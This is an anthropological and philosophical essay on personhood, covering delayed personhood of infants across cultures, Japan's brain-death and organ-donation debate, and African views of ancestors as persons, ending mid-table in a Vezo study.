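In some communities, a newborn may not count as a full member for a few days or even several years. Lancy (2013), in *Babies Aren't Persons*, calls this delayed personhood. The term covers at least three beliefs. A community may hold that a newborn is not a person, that it has only part of a person's standing, or that it is a person who has come from somewhere else and may go back. If a dead baby had no funeral, that alone does not show which of these its parents believed.

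### No standing, some standing or a previous life

Netsilik Inuit parents in Arctic Canada had about four days after a birth to name the baby or decide not to keep it. The Netsilik regarded a named baby as a social person, so killing one was murder.

The Salic law, a sixth-century Frankish code, gave babies limited standing. The fine for killing a baby boy was 60 sous and for a baby girl 30, compared with 600 for a free woman of childbearing age. These fines may reflect a family's loss more than beliefs about what a baby was, since the highest was for killing a woman who could bear children. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti also holds that infants have yet to earn full standing.

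Alma Gottlieb, an American anthropologist who lived with the Beng of Côte d'Ivoire, reports that they see every newborn as an ancestor returning to life from *wrugbe*, the land of the dead. The baby begins to leave *wrugbe* only when the stump of its umbilical cord drops off, and it needs several years to leave completely. If it dies before the stump falls, the Beng hold no funeral, because in their view it never left. Adults talk to babies and expect them to understand, because they believe the people of *wrugbe* know every language. A diviner may explain that a crying baby wants cowrie shells, which the dead use as money.

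A Beng baby therefore has a past, wishes and claims on its parents, which makes it a person in the sense used here. The doubt is about whether it will stay. *Where Have All the Babies Gone?* (Gottlieb 2000) called for an anthropology of infants and their caretakers. The Beng case is a good argument for one, because a researcher who recorded only the missing funeral would wrongly conclude that the Beng did not consider the baby a person.

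Other peoples blame infants for their actions. The Yoruba of Nigeria speak of *abiku*, children "born to die", who rejoin their spirit companions after a short life and are then reborn to torment the same parents. Among the Ijaw, also of Nigeria, a diviner may tell a woman who keeps losing pregnancies that her living child is killing the others because it wants no younger rivals. The diviner thus treats the child as capable of jealousy and planning.

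The Ashanti of Ghana had another reason to wait before treating a newborn as a person. For a time after the birth, they were not certain whether the baby was a human child or a wandering ghost. If it died during that time, they concluded it had been a ghost.

### Still being made

The Wari' of the western Brazilian Amazon describe a newborn as "still being made" and compare it to unripe fruit. The anthropologists Beth Conklin and Lynn Morgan compared Wari' and American ideas about babies in a 1996 article. In the Wari' view, the father's semen builds up the foetus over repeated intercourse, the mother contributes her blood, and her milk continues to build the baby's body after birth. Mother and baby stay in seclusion for the first weeks.

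The fluids that form a baby's body also make it kin to the people who gave them. The baby becomes a person as these exchanges accumulate, so nobody could name the moment it happens. Its personhood can weaken if the exchanges stop.

Conklin and Morgan argued that Americans also base personhood on the body, but on something an individual body has on its own, such as a heartbeat or the ability to survive outside the womb. The two sides in the American dispute over abortion disagree about when a being becomes a person, yet both assume that this happens at a definite point and only once. A Wari' mother who calls her baby unfinished does not share that assumption, so she is not taking either side.

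The comparison has the problem Spiro identified, since it sets American public argument beside Wari' ideas about everyday feeding and sex. American parents who name a foetus, talk to it and show friends the ultrasound picture are also making a person through relationships, regardless of what they would say about the importance of a heartbeat. The difference in public ideas still matters, because Americans write theirs into law.

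### Lancy's two hundred cases

Lancy collected more than 200 cases from ethnography, history and archaeology. They come from every inhabited region and run from the Mesolithic, the period just before farming, to the present. He grouped similar cases and arrived at three models of infancy.

In the "Not Yet Ripe" model, babies lack something a person needs, such as firmness, speech or sense. Nurzay women in Afghanistan said they swaddle newborns because a newborn's flesh is like uncooked meat and swaddling makes it solid. In the "Unconnected" model, a baby still belongs to its mother's body and needs a rite to join it to everyone else. The Soninké of West Africa first deal properly with the umbilical cord and placenta. Then a griot, or praise singer, performs, people exchange gifts, and ritual leaders acknowledge the child. The most common model, "Two Worlds", places the baby between the human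 world and that of spirits, gods or ancestors, as the Beng do.

The change comes at very different ages, as these examples from the survey show.

| People | What marks the change | When |
|---|---|---|
| Tamang (Nepal) | Joining the father's clan | After three days |
| Mandinka (West Africa) | Head-shaving ceremony | Eighth day |
| Bororo (Brazil) | Naming, once the body has "hardened" | Five to six months |
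| Gusii (Kenya) | Acquiring "sense" | Six or seven years |
| Ambonwari (Papua New Guinea) | Initiation of boys | Six or seven years |

Not all of these changes turn a non-person into a person. The Mandinka ceremony makes a baby a fully recognised member of its family, and the Tamang baby gains a clan. Ambonwari boys become Ambonwari. A boy of five can already talk, quarrel and run errands, so he takes part in social life, but he is not yet a member of his people. Lancy groups all of these under delayed personhood, and he sometimes writes as if being a non-person, not being human and having low value were the same.

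The survey is also a poor guide to how common delayed personhood is. Lancy concludes that most societies see infants as not yet persons, but he did not choose his 200 cases at random, and he describes them as ones where a delay is evident. Researchers gave a likely age or stage for the change in only 43 of them. The estimate fell in the first year for about 15 of these and between the ages of five and nine for 16.

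Lancy's other evidence is that archaeologists all over the world have found infants buried apart from adults, which he takes to confirm that the dead babies had no place in the community. But the Mapuche of South America bury infants near the house because they believe this makes it harder for anything to turn the child into a demon. A grave outside the cemetery can therefore be meant to protect the child, and an archaeologist could not know this without such testimony.

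### Mothers and infant death in north-east Brazil

Lancy names six pressures that lead so many peoples to wait before counting a newborn as a person. Babies often die or fall ill, childbirth endangers the mother, other people share the care, families quarrel, some births are unwanted, and parents value children for their future work. He puts infant death first. In the societies for which he has figures, between a fifth and a half of children died before age five. Parents who waited might suffer less when a baby died, and the Ayoreo of South America gave that reason for leaving sickly babies unnamed for weeks or months.

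The explanation fits the Ayoreo well, but it treats whether a baby counts as a person, how much its parents love it and whether they keep it alive as the same question. The Tapirapé of Brazil allowed no woman more than three living children and buried a fourth at birth. They told the anthropologist Charles Wagley, "We do not want to see hunger in their eyes." They pitied the child, and that pity did not depend on thinking it was nobody. When a Tonga baby in southern Africa died unnamed, the old women told its mother to stop wailing because it was only a ghost. She grieved even though the baby had no public standing as a person.

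A fierce argument over when a newborn becomes a person concerns Alto do Cruzeiro, a shantytown in the Brazilian state of Pernambuco. In *To Live And Die in Shantytown*, Scheper-Hughes (1990) recalls arriving there in 1965 as a Peace Corps volunteer and asking her host why the church bells rang so often. "It's nothing," the woman replied, "just another little angel gone to heaven."

In *Death without Weeping*, the anthropologist Scheper-Hughes describes mothers who distinguished babies likely to thrive from those born "already wanting to die". They nurtured the first and sometimes let the others die *a míngua*, of neglect. Lasco (2015) quotes her as writing in the book that mother love is "attenuated and delayed" where nobody can count on a child surviving. Scheper-Hughes also reported that women scolded a mother who cried for an infant, and that they felt affection for a baby, but not as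 a little person with traits of its own. She blamed poverty for this. She first called it "ethnoeugenic selective neglect" but later dropped the label as unfortunate.

Marilyn Nations and Linda-Anne Rebhun replied to Scheper-Hughes in 1988, using fieldwork from the same period in a similar community. They argued that she had misread the mothers' grief because its form came from folk Catholicism, and that poor families could not get medical care. *Cumbered Cries* (Nations, Corlis and Feitosa, 2015) added evidence from interviews in the neighbouring state of Ceará. Its main sample was 58 accounts of a child's death, and 51 of the mothers had lost a total of 103 children under five.

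All of the mothers said they sobbed when they learned of the death. They hid their crying afterwards in the belief that tears wet a baby angel's wings and keep it from reaching heaven. More than half had heard people say that a mother should not attend her child's funeral. In private they kept photographs, birth certificates and clothes. One woman, told by a doctor to burn her baby's blankets, hid them in a box in the yard and went out every day to smell them and cry. Families too poor for a coffin lined a cardboard box with paper and flowers. They buried babies at busy crossroads so that passers-by could baptise them, another case in which burial outside the cemetery showed care.

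This is strong evidence that calm behaviour in public did not mean indifference. The interview settings may also explain part of the disagreement. Nations spoke to women in their own sleeping quarters, while Scheper-Hughes's local assistant scolded women for grieving during the interviews.

Mothers' accounts of their grief are weaker evidence that nobody withheld care. A mother who had let a baby die would have good reason not to say so, and a mother can also grieve for a baby she had judged unable to live. In a study of 127 infant deaths in Ceará, published in 2000, Terra de Souza and colleagues found 27 in which the mother had thought the baby doomed and refused to leave it in hospital. But refusing hospital was not always neglect. Dona Elenice took two-month-old twins to hospital, where one died. Doctors expected the other to die too, so Dona Elenice took the baby home, gave her what remedies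 she could and held her, wanting her to die in comfort and not in a place of fear. A hospital record would show only that a mother had removed a dying child from treatment.

Nations and colleagues also point out that infant mortality in the north-east fell from 97.1 per 1,000 in 1980 to 23 per 1,000 in 2010, although they know of no programme that set out to change mothers' attitudes. They take this as a sign that those attitudes had not been causing the deaths. This is only weak evidence against Scheper-Hughes, who thought the attitudes came from poverty and frequent death. If she was right, the attitudes should have faded without any campaign as access to clean water and rehydration treatment improved and incomes rose.

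Both sides describe the dead baby as someone. Scheper-Hughes reported that families in Alto do Cruzeiro counted their little angels in heaven as members. In Ceará, a father called Chico drank and wept after his son died, until he dreamed three days in a row that the boy was begging him to stop so the boy could go to heaven. Chico gave up drinking because he thought he owed it to his son. A mother there said, "There are ex-husbands, ex-in-laws, ex-everybody, except ex-children." So even in a place that became famous for mothers' detachment, parents could feel obligations to a baby who had died.

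### What adults think infants can do

Communities that wait to recognize a baby as a person may also think it has less mental ability. To find out, researchers would need to ask people about infants' abilities separately from their status, which most of the ethnographers Lancy quotes did not do.

*How Does the Mind Grow?* (Meng, Oguni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed adults in Australia, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about 40 mental capacities, ranging from detecting smells to doing calculations and telling right from wrong. For each capacity, participants answered the question "At what age do you think a person first becomes capable of this?" (as worded in Nagoya University's *Born with or learned?*).

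The researchers grouped the capacities by patterns in the answers rather than sorting them in advance, and they found the same two groups in every country. People thought that seeing, fear, hunger and pain come early, and that reasoning, beliefs, self-restraint and pride come later. When another group of Japanese participants judged how far each capacity comes from nature or nurture, they mostly attributed the early ones to nature and the later ones to learning.

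The agreement does not mean the answers are correct. Most participants thought children could understand other people's feelings from about four years, according to Rutgers University's *In the Nature Versus Nurture Debate, Intuition Is a Common Denominator*, but infants show signs of empathy by nine months. The sample is also narrow. The team recruited hundreds of people through an online survey. *Across Cultures, People Share Beliefs on How Children’s Minds Grow*, from the Association for Psychological Science, quotes Meng as saying "we don't know whether this mind perception is universal". Few participants are likely to have come from communities like those in Lancy's survey, so the study cannot show whether the Gusii or the Beng would answer the same way.

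The study shows that people can think infants have limited mental abilities and still grant them full standing. All six countries treat a newborn as a legal person, yet the participants thought reason and self-restraint come years later. A Gusii elder who says that children acquire sense at six or seven may largely agree with the participants about the mind. He differs about what personhood requires, holding that a child without sense is not yet a valid human being.

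The Beng, by contrast, credit a baby a few weeks old with understanding every language, far more than American parents would, yet they think it has not fully arrived. Across these cases, how much people think a newborn understands is a poor guide to the standing they give it.

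## Brain death in Japan and the end of the person

People disagree about when a person's life ends as well as when it begins. For almost thirty years, people in Japan debated whether patients were dead if their brains had stopped working but their hearts still beat. The law that ended the debate in 1997 let citizens decide in advance whether that condition would count as their death.

### Cardiac death and brain death

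Cardiac death is the permanent end of heartbeat and breathing, and until the late 1960s it was the only medical standard of death. Brain death is the irreversible loss of all functions of the brain, including the brainstem, the lower part that drives breathing. Anyone who loses the brainstem stops breathing, and the heart soon stops too, so before ventilators, the two kinds of death occurred together. As the physician Guy Micco explains in *Deadly Disputes* (Lock and Capron, 1995), a ventilator can take over the breathing of a patient whose brain no longer works at all. The heart then keeps beating, sometimes for weeks, and the skin stays warm. A patient in a vegetative state is not brain dead, because the brainstem still works and the patient breathes unaided.

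Transplant surgery gave doctors a reason to choose between the two standards. A widely accepted rule allows surgeons to take vital organs only from the dead. According to *Over 17,000 Waiting for Organ Transplants in Japan*, donors in Japan can give kidneys, a pancreas and corneas after the heart has stopped, but a heart, lungs or liver only after brain death. So a heart surgeon there needs a donor who is legally dead but whose heart is still beating.

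In the United States the new definition met little public resistance. The anthropologist Margaret Lock (1997), in *Culture, Technology and the New Death*, describes how a Harvard Medical School committee proposed in 1968 that doctors could declare patients in irreversible coma dead. The committee wanted to relieve patients, families and hospitals of the burden of prolonged treatment. It also noted that the old criteria could cause controversy when surgeons tried to obtain organs. In 1981 a presidential commission proposed a model law, the Uniform Determination of Death Act, under which either cardiac death or death of the whole brain is enough to declare a person dead. Most states adopted it.

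### The Wada transplant and the long dispute

The surgeon Juro Wada performed Japan's first heart transplant in Sapporo in 1968, a few months after the world's first, in South Africa. The press celebrated it, but the recipient died two and a half months later. Critics accused Wada of murder, though he was not convicted. Lock reports that most Japanese came to believe that the donor had not been brain dead and that the recipient had not been ill enough to need a new heart. In 1991 the president of the Japan Medical Association testified that somebody had tampered with the recipient's original heart after it was removed, perhaps to make it look more diseased.

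According to the philosopher Masahiro Morioka's *Reconsidering Brain Death* (2001), heart transplantation was then taboo for fifteen years. In 1983 the health ministry appointed a committee, which published criteria for diagnosing brain death in 1985. The committee said that doctors could determine whether a brain had died, but only a consensus of the Japanese people could settle whether brain death was the death of a human being.

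Two bestselling books by journalists attacked the new definition on different grounds. Michi Nakajima's *Invisible Death* argued that people at a relative's bedside cannot accept a warm, moist body as a corpse. Takashi Tachibana's *Brain Death* argued that the tests detect only the loss of observable functions, so some brain cells might survive, and with them some inner consciousness. A better test might have reassured Tachibana, who was worried about the self that has experiences, but no brain test can measure what the patient still is to the family, which was Nakajima's concern.

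More scandals followed. Surgeons took a kidney and pancreas from a mentally disabled woman without her consent or her parents'. Another team removed a man's kidneys with his family's consent but did not tell them that his heart was still beating. In 1992 television viewers watched police walk the corridors of Osaka University Hospital to stop surgeons from removing a liver. A car had hit the donor, who had offered his organs in his will. His family agreed, and three medical teams had found him brain dead. The police said that they had to investigate an accidental death and that he was not legally dead until his heart stopped. By the time the surgeons took out the liver, it could no longer be transplanted.

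Between 1983 and 1996 there were at least twenty national surveys on brain death, and the share of people who accepted it as death rose from 29% to about 45%. In 1997 parliament considered two bills. One treated brain death as death for everyone. Under the other, from Seiichi Kaneda, a brain-dead patient was alive, but surgeons could take organs if the patient had agreed in advance and the family consented. Parliament rejected Kaneda's bill and rewrote the other as a compromise.

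Under the 1997 law, a patient was legally dead at brain death only if he had agreed in writing to donate his organs and his family did not object. Otherwise he was legally alive until his heart stopped. So of two patients with identical brain damage, one could be legally dead because he had a donor card while the other was legally alive. Critics called this irrational. Morioka defended the law because he thought that how people understand death is part of how they understand themselves, and that the state should not decide it for them.

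### The 2009 revision and the number of donors

Surgeons did not perform Japan's second heart transplant from a brain-dead donor until 1999. Donors remained few, and children under fifteen could not donate because their written wishes had no legal force. An adult heart is too big for a small child, so families took children with failing hearts abroad for transplants.

Parliament revised the law in 2009, and the changes took effect in July 2010. A family may now consent if the patient's wishes are unknown, and children can become donors. Morioka regards the revision as ending the choice between two deaths. But Kato (2013), in *Conscience in health care and the definitions of death*, finds that cardiac death is still the default and that brain death applies only to organ donors. *Cultural sensitivity in brain death determination* also reports that families must consent before doctors can declare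 brain death, and that they can override a patient who wanted to donate.

Japan had 86 brain-dead donors before the revision and more than a thousand by the end of 2024. *In-hospital systems for organ donation after brain death in Japan* reports that 79.2% of all these donations rested on the family's consent alone. Part of the early increase was a shift from donation after cardiac death to donation after brain death. Kato noted in 2013 that the combined total had stayed about the same, so some families may simply have agreed to donation at an earlier stage.

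The number of brain-dead donors has since reached record highs. The Japan News' *Brain-Dead Organ Donors Hit Record High in Fy2024* (2025) reports 139 brain-dead donors in the year to March 2025 and only nine donors after circulatory death. *Brain-Dead Organ Donors in Japan Hit Record High of 134* (2025) reports 134 brain-dead donors in the first eleven months of 2025, already more than in any earlier calendar year. Even so, Japan had 1.13 organ donors per million people in 2024, compared with 7.75 in South Korea and 49.70 in the United States. More than 17,000 people were waiting for an organ in March 2026, and fewer than 4% of those on the list receive one.

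### A person among relatives

Lock attributes the dispute partly to how Japanese people understand the person. In her lecture in *Deadly Disputes*, she describes an individual at the centre of a network of obligations, whose personhood takes shape "in the space of ongoing human relationships". The *kokoro*, the emotional centre of a human being, traditionally lies in the chest rather than the head. Many people told Lock that death is a process, which makes it hard to accept a diagnosis that fixes the moment of death. Some also felt that they had to look after a dead relative's body properly while the relative was becoming an ancestor.

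By contrast, the American bioethicist Tristram Engelhardt distinguished human biological life from human personal life. On his view, the person is gone once the upper brain has stopped working, and what remains is a collection of organs. He would therefore have counted patients in a vegetative state as dead too.

In *Twice Dead* (2002), Lock also asked why North Americans had accepted brain death so easily. She pointed to a long European history of treating corpses as objects that could be traded, and to greater trust in doctors. Her argument is therefore about institutions as well as ideas of the person.

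The anthropologist Emiko Ohnuki-Tierney also looked for the cultural bases of transplant medicine in *Brain death and organ transplantation* (1994). She argues that transplantation treats the brain as the centre of consciousness and every other organ as a replaceable part. People who do not locate the person in the brain have no reason to accept that division. Like Lock, she considered gift giving. A Japanese seasonal gift normally brings something in return, but the family of an anonymous donor can expect nothing from a stranger. An organ is literally a detachable part of a person, but unlike the pigs the Auhelawa give at funerals, it creates no lasting tie between giver and recipient.

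Morioka gave the fullest account of the family's part in death. In *Brain-Dead Person* (1989), he argued that for those close to a brain-dead patient, whether he has actually died depends on the life they have shared with him. A doctor who met a boy last week may see a corpse while the boy's father still sees his son. Another philosopher, Yoshihiko Komatsu, called this "resonating death", meaning that the dying person and the family go through the death together.

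If the family takes part in the death, it should have some say in declaring it, and most Japanese seem to agree. In a government survey in 2000, 70% thought that a diagnosis of brain death and the removal of organs should require both the donor's prior agreement and the family's. About 21% thought the donor's agreement was enough, and only 2.1% thought the family's was enough. The respondents evidently did not think that a person belongs to the family. Morioka adds that many Japanese consider a person's view of death so private that even close relatives may not know it, which fits poorly with the idea that the self consists wholly of relationships.

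### Distrust, legal caution and hospitals

Many Japanese deny that traditional culture has anything to do with the dispute. In *Reconsidering the Japanese Negative Attitude Toward Brain Death and Organ Transplantation*, Yoshida (2004) argues that the main cause is mistrust of physicians, who have often concealed scandals and told patients little. He cites the sociologist Jiro Nudeshima, who found that city life since the Second World War had changed or eliminated most of the customs on which the cultural explanation depends. One comparison of opinion polls suggested that more Germans than Japanese believe in reincarnation. Kato also objects that a nation that valued keeping the body whole would be unlikely to cremate its dead.

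The cultural explanation also had political uses. The conservative philosopher Takeshi Umehara said that the Japanese dislike transplants because they reject unnatural things. The producer of a popular television programme about brain death told Lock that he had deliberately contrasted a morally sound Japan with a cold, rational West. Such statements express an ideology about Japan and are weak evidence of what a family feels at a bedside. But people who deny that tradition matters may also be trying to avoid sounding like Umehara.

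Distrust explains much of the opposition, since opponents cited it in survey after survey. It doesn't easily explain why some people would let surgeons take a heart from a donor they would not call dead. In a 1991 government poll, 55% of respondents approved of heart transplants, but only 51% of men and 39% of women accepted brain death as the end of life. Nakajima held a similar combination of views, and Kaneda wrote it into a bill. Someone who objected only because doctors might misdiagnose death would have good reason to oppose the transplant too. The poll is not conclusive, because Lock found that many people would let others do what they would refuse for themselves.

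By 1995 Japanese surgeons had performed more liver transplants from living donors than surgeons in any other country, and kidney donation between relatives was common, so there was no general horror of transplants. Both explanations fit this fact, because a living donor can speak for himself and usually gives to his own family.

Legal caution best explains why Japanese surgeons rarely took organs from brain-dead donors before 1997. Japan's bar federation opposed recognising brain death, and campaigners repeatedly filed murder complaints against transplant doctors, so a surgeon who removed a beating heart risked prosecution. After 1997 the exact rule on consent mattered a great deal, since donations became far more common once a 2010 change let families consent without a donor card. Beliefs about the person can hardly have changed that quickly.

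Even under the new rule, Japan's donation rate is only about a seventh of South Korea's, although Korea also has a Confucian tradition of duty to the family. Hospitals are part of the reason. Only about a third of the roughly 900 institutions that can handle donations have ever done so, and the health ministry attributes part of the recent rise to a programme in which experienced hospitals advise others. Donor totals alone can't separate hospital inexperience from family reluctance. Researchers would also need to know how often doctors ask families and how often the families refuse.

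### Americans who reject brain death

Many people in Western countries also doubt brain death, which suggests that the disagreement is not really between Japanese and Western ideas of the person. Morioka put the proportion of Japanese who reject brain death at between 20% and 40%, and cited research that found about the same proportion of doubters in the United States. In 1997, 30% of the members of the German parliament supported a bill declaring that brain death is not human death. A 1985 Gallup poll found many Americans afraid that doctors might declare them dead too early if they signed a donor card, a fear many Japanese shared.

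In the United States, New Jersey's Declaration of Death Act of 1991 exempts people with religious objections to brain death, and New York's guidelines accommodate both religious and moral objections.

| | When brain death counts as death | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1997 law | Only for donors who agreed in writing | No donor card, or the family's objection |
| Japan since 2010 | Only for organ donation | The patient's earlier refusal, or the family's objection |
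| New Jersey | By default | A religious objection |

The exemption mattered to the family of Jahi McMath, a 13-year-old girl whom doctors in California declared brain dead in 2013. IFLScience reports that her relatives believed a person remains alive as long as the heart beats, and that they distrusted the hospital's motives for wanting to end her life support. They eventually moved her to a hospital in New Jersey, where the law would respect their belief. Scholars have likewise attributed Japanese resistance to beliefs about what keeps a person alive and to distrust of doctors.

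None of the 32 intensive-care doctors Lock interviewed for *Twice Dead* thought brain death ends biological life, though all agreed that it leads to biological death (quoted in Keown 2017). Keown, a scholar of Buddhist ethics, once held that brain death is death but later changed his mind. If a brain-dead body is biologically alive, calling the patient dead depends on a judgement that the person is gone, which Engelhardt made openly.

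The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for U.S. states, began revising the 1981 act's definition of death in 2021 but suspended the work in 2023 because participants could not agree. The act requires the loss of all brain functions, and one dispute was over patients who meet the standard tests but whose brains still regulate some hormones. Tachibana had raised a similar doubt about Japan's tests in 1986. Participants also disagreed over whether doctors should need the family's consent before testing, as they already do in Japan.

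Morioka noticed that Japan, Germany and Denmark, where objections were strong, had all debated brain death nationally in the 1980s and 1990s. In North America the discussion stayed mostly among doctors and bioethicists. He concluded that Japan's unusual law resulted from its long public debate. Public doubts may have caused the debate as much as they resulted from it, but his explanation fits the surveys better than one based on national character. Similar minorities in Japan and the United States think that a patient with a beating heart is still alive. Japan made their view the legal default, while most American states allow no exception for it.

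## Ancestors as members of the community

In many societies people continue to deal with relatives who died long ago. They make offerings to the dead, tell them about journeys and marriages, and suspect them when a child falls ill. If the dead have claims on the living, and the living hold them to duties in return, then the dead are still persons in the sense used so far, though dying alone does not give someone this standing.

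### Who becomes an ancestor

Meyer Fortes (1965), in *Some Reflections on Ancestor Worship in Africa*, defined an ancestor as a named dead forebear who has living descendants of the right kind and receives rites from them. A ghost does not need a name, descendants or rites. The Thonga of southern Africa, for example, distinguish the ghosts of childless people, who can be a nuisance, from ancestors, whose descendants bring them offerings.

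His main example was the Tallensi, farmers in northern Ghana. When a Tallensi man dies, the funeral rites first remove him from his place in society. Later rites bring him "back home" to his family. Even then, his descendants do not properly serve him until he shows himself in their lives, usually through some misfortune, and they give him a shrine.

Only a son can make the offerings, and only once his father is dead. Until then he is legally a minor, even if his own children are adults. After the death, he must address earlier ancestors through his father. The heir therefore gains from the death, and some peoples openly acknowledge this. *Pietas in Ancestor Worship* (Fortes, 1960) cites a rule of the neighbouring Nankanse that a first-born son may not touch his father's weapons or look into his grain store.

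Character does not affect whether someone becomes an ancestor. A liar or a neglectful father who leaves a son becomes an ancestor equal to any other. People revered one of Fortes's friends, a chief's trusted councillor, for his wisdom, but they pointed him out as a man in danger of never becoming an ancestor because he had no surviving sons.

Tallensi ancestors send trouble to descendants who neglect them, even unknowingly, and they trouble upright and wicked people alike. But the Tallensi think that faithful offerings oblige the ancestors in turn to act justly, though not to be kind.

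Fortes concluded that a parent's authority survives death, rather than the whole man. Among the Tallensi this is hard to check, because the father who brings up a child also has legal authority over it. The Ashanti of southern Ghana separate the two roles. An Ashanti father is close to his young children, and they remember him fondly, but they do not worship him. Their mother's brother may instead receive a sacred stool and offerings as an ancestor, but usually only if he held authority in the lineage. This is good evidence that affection does not make someone an ancestor.

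Tallensi ancestor worship does not depend on a theory of the afterlife. When Fortes pressed elders about how the dead live, they mostly asked how anyone could know. A wife has one funeral in her husband's settlement, which recognises her as a wife and mother, and another in her father's lineage, which recognises her as a daughter and sister. No Tallensi would infer from this that she has two souls.

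### Whether ancestors are simply dead elders

Igor Kopytoff (1971), in *Ancestors as Elders in Africa*, thought that Fortes had still made too much of the fact that ancestors are dead. The Suku of south-western Congo, with whom he had worked, trace descent through women and have no separate word for ancestors. They call anyone older than the speaker, alive or dead, *mbuta* (plural *bambuta*).

The Suku told Kopytoff that appealing to a living elder and appealing to a dead one are the same activity. Before the big hunts of the dry season, every Suku man asks an elder for luck. He pleads, complains and asks forgiveness, and the elder scolds him mildly and gives him white clay. Young men go to the middle-aged, and the middle-aged go to the old. The oldest men have only dead elders left to ask, so they go at night to a crossroads or to the grave of any lineage member who was older than they are.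 They bring palm wine, mushrooms and roots, and speak as they would to the living. When someone is ill, they may ask the dead, "Why do you not look after us properly?"

He argued that "worship" is therefore a mistranslation, since any word for how the Suku treat their dead elders, whether "worship" or "respect", must also apply to how they treat their living ones. Jomo Kenyatta, a Kikuyu who later became Kenya's first president, had also denied that his people worship their ancestors. He preferred the word "communion", and compared an offering to the empty chair that a European family might keep at table for a dead member.

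The argument may also explain where ancestors matter. The Tiv of Nigeria and the Nuer of South Sudan have lineages much like those of the Tallensi but do not worship ancestors, which had puzzled Fortes. Kopytoff pointed out that old age gives Tiv and Nuer elders little power over their juniors, so there is no reason to expect them to have it after death. Authority in life is not enough on its own, though. Elders among the Songye of Congo have it, but their relationship with the living ends soon after death because the Songye think the dead are reborn in their grandchildren.

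His critics based part of their reply on vocabulary. In a letter titled *The authority of ancestors*, Fortes (1981) reported that the Tallensi word for an elder, *kpeem*, never refers to the dead, which he had checked with a scholar who was a native speaker. But another Tallensi word, *yaab*, means both a living grandparent and an ancestor, so each side could cite a word in its favour. Fortes added that Christians who call God "Father" are not confusing him with a living man, which suggests that a shared word is weak evidence that people see ancestors and living elders as the same.

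James Brain, in *The authority of ancestors* (Brain, Ruel and Kopytoff, 1982), pointed out that in Bantu languages the usual word for an ancestral spirit belongs to a different noun class from words for living people and animals. He also wrote that among the Luguru of Tanzania, an elder may possess such a spirit but cannot be one until he dies. Noun classes are as doubtful a guide here as they were for the Ojibwe, since the Swahili class Brain cites also includes the word for a prophet, who may be alive. His account of Luguru elders is better evidence because it concerns what a living man can be.

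Ancestors and living elders also differ in practice. The sociologist C. J. Calhoun, in *The authority of ancestors* (Kopytoff and Calhoun, 1981), observed that an ancestor can define a lineage, because its members are those descended from him. An elder brother is also an elder, but the lineage as a whole is not descended from him. And Fortes pointed out that a Tallensi man cannot sacrifice to a living elder. In the letter that Calhoun was answering, Kopytoff had already denied saying that living and dead elders are alike in every respect. He claimed only that Africans care less about the boundary between the living and the dead than about the one between their own lineage and outsiders.

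Kopytoff's account fits the Suku well, but he was too quick to extend it to the Tallensi. In the accounts of the two peoples, a Suku elder keeps his standing when he dies, while a Tallensi father loses his and has to regain it through rites. So the Tallensi would not make a childless old man a full ancestor, but by the Suku rule his younger relatives could still visit his grave, since he was older than they are.

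### Menkiti and Gyekye on becoming a person

Malcolm Ruel, who wrote about the Kuria of East Africa, suggested in the 1982 letters that elders and ancestors both owe their status to their juniors. The dead depend on their juniors even more, because they need people to remember them. Two years later, Ifeanyi Menkiti's essay *Person and Community in African Traditional Thought* made a similar dependence part of a theory of the person.

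Menkiti holds that nobody is a person merely by being human. Ansah and Mensah, in *Gyekye's Moderate Communitarianism*, quote his view that in Africa it is "the community which defines the person as person", rather than a fixed quality such as reason or memory. In his view, people become persons by taking part in communal life and meeting the obligations of their position. They can do this well or badly, so personhood comes in degrees and a human being can fail to achieve it. The dead remain persons while the living remember them by name. Once nobody does, they join the nameless dead and are no longer persons.

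He cited funerals as evidence, saying they are brief for a child and elaborate for an old person. He also noted that English speakers can call a baby "it" but not an adult.

The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye objected to Menkiti's view in *Person and community in African thought* (Gyekye, 2002). He argues that what people acquire during their lives is status, habits and character, and that they must already be persons to acquire them. Being a person therefore cannot be something they acquire or the community confers. On this view, Menkiti has mistaken degrees of moral achievement for degrees of being a person.

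Gyekye also rejects the evidence. English uses "it" for babies, but Akan, his own language, uses the same pronoun for a baby as for an adult. The scale of a funeral depends on the dead person's social position, so an old man who dies poor may get a simple burial too, though nobody doubts that he was a person. When the Akan say that a cruel man "is not a person", they are judging his conduct, and they still think he deserves moral concern as a human being.

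The weak step is the claim that whoever acquires status must already be a person. A woman who becomes a judge existed beforehand, but she was not already a judge. Menkiti can likewise say that a human being existed first and then became a person. *Ancestral Existence and the Mind's Afterlife* describes how Anthony Oyowe develops this reply by treating human beings as natural things and persons as social ones. On this view, an ancestor is a dead human being whose standing as a person continues because the community collectively intends it to.

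Gyekye's argument about the cruel man is stronger. If people who say that he is not a person still think it wrong to treat him as an animal, he still has some claims on them, and they mean something else by the saying. But this evidence is about the Akan, and even Akan philosophers disagree about how far personhood depends on social recognition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person* contrasts Gyekye's account with Kwasi Wiredu's very different one.

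Among the Tallensi, a wastrel who leaves a son becomes an ancestor but a wise councillor without one does not, which is a problem for Menkiti. If personhood grows as people meet their obligations, and remembered ancestors keep what they earned, the councillor should have the better claim. Menkiti could reply that having children is itself an obligation to the community. But meeting that obligation depends largely on luck, and the reply does not explain why the wastrel's other failures don't count against him.

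### Vezo answers about a dead man

The Vezo, whose views on inheritance Rita Astuti tested with the story of the abandoned baby, also deal often with their ancestors. They tell their ancestors of their plans before building a house or going on a long journey. A dead relative may come in a dream to complain that her tomb is dirty. Children have no duties to the ancestors, and adults say that only people who have become full persons by having children are wise enough to understand such matters.

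Astuti and Harris (2008), in *Understanding Mortality and the Life of the Ancestors in Rural Madagascar*, tested what the Vezo of one fishing village think happens to a dead man's mind. They interviewed 56 children and adolescents aged 8 to 17 and 46 adults aged 19 to 71. Half of each group heard a story about a corpse, and half heard one about a tomb.

In the corpse story, a hard-working man called Rampy has a severe attack of malaria. His wife and children take him to hospital, where he gets four injections, but he dies three days later. In the tomb story, a man called Rapeto dies with many of his grandchildren around him. They often dream of him, and the family is happy to have finished the work on his tomb.

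The researchers then asked 14 questions. Seven were about the body, such as whether the dead man's heart beats, and seven were about the mind, such as whether he knows his wife's name or misses his children. On average, people who heard the corpse story said 12.1 of the 14 functions had stopped, compared with 9.9 for the tomb story. The table gives the share who said all 14 had stopped.

| | Corpse story | Tomb story |
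|---|---|---|
| Ages 8 to 17 | 46% | 4% |
| Adults | 35% | 17% |

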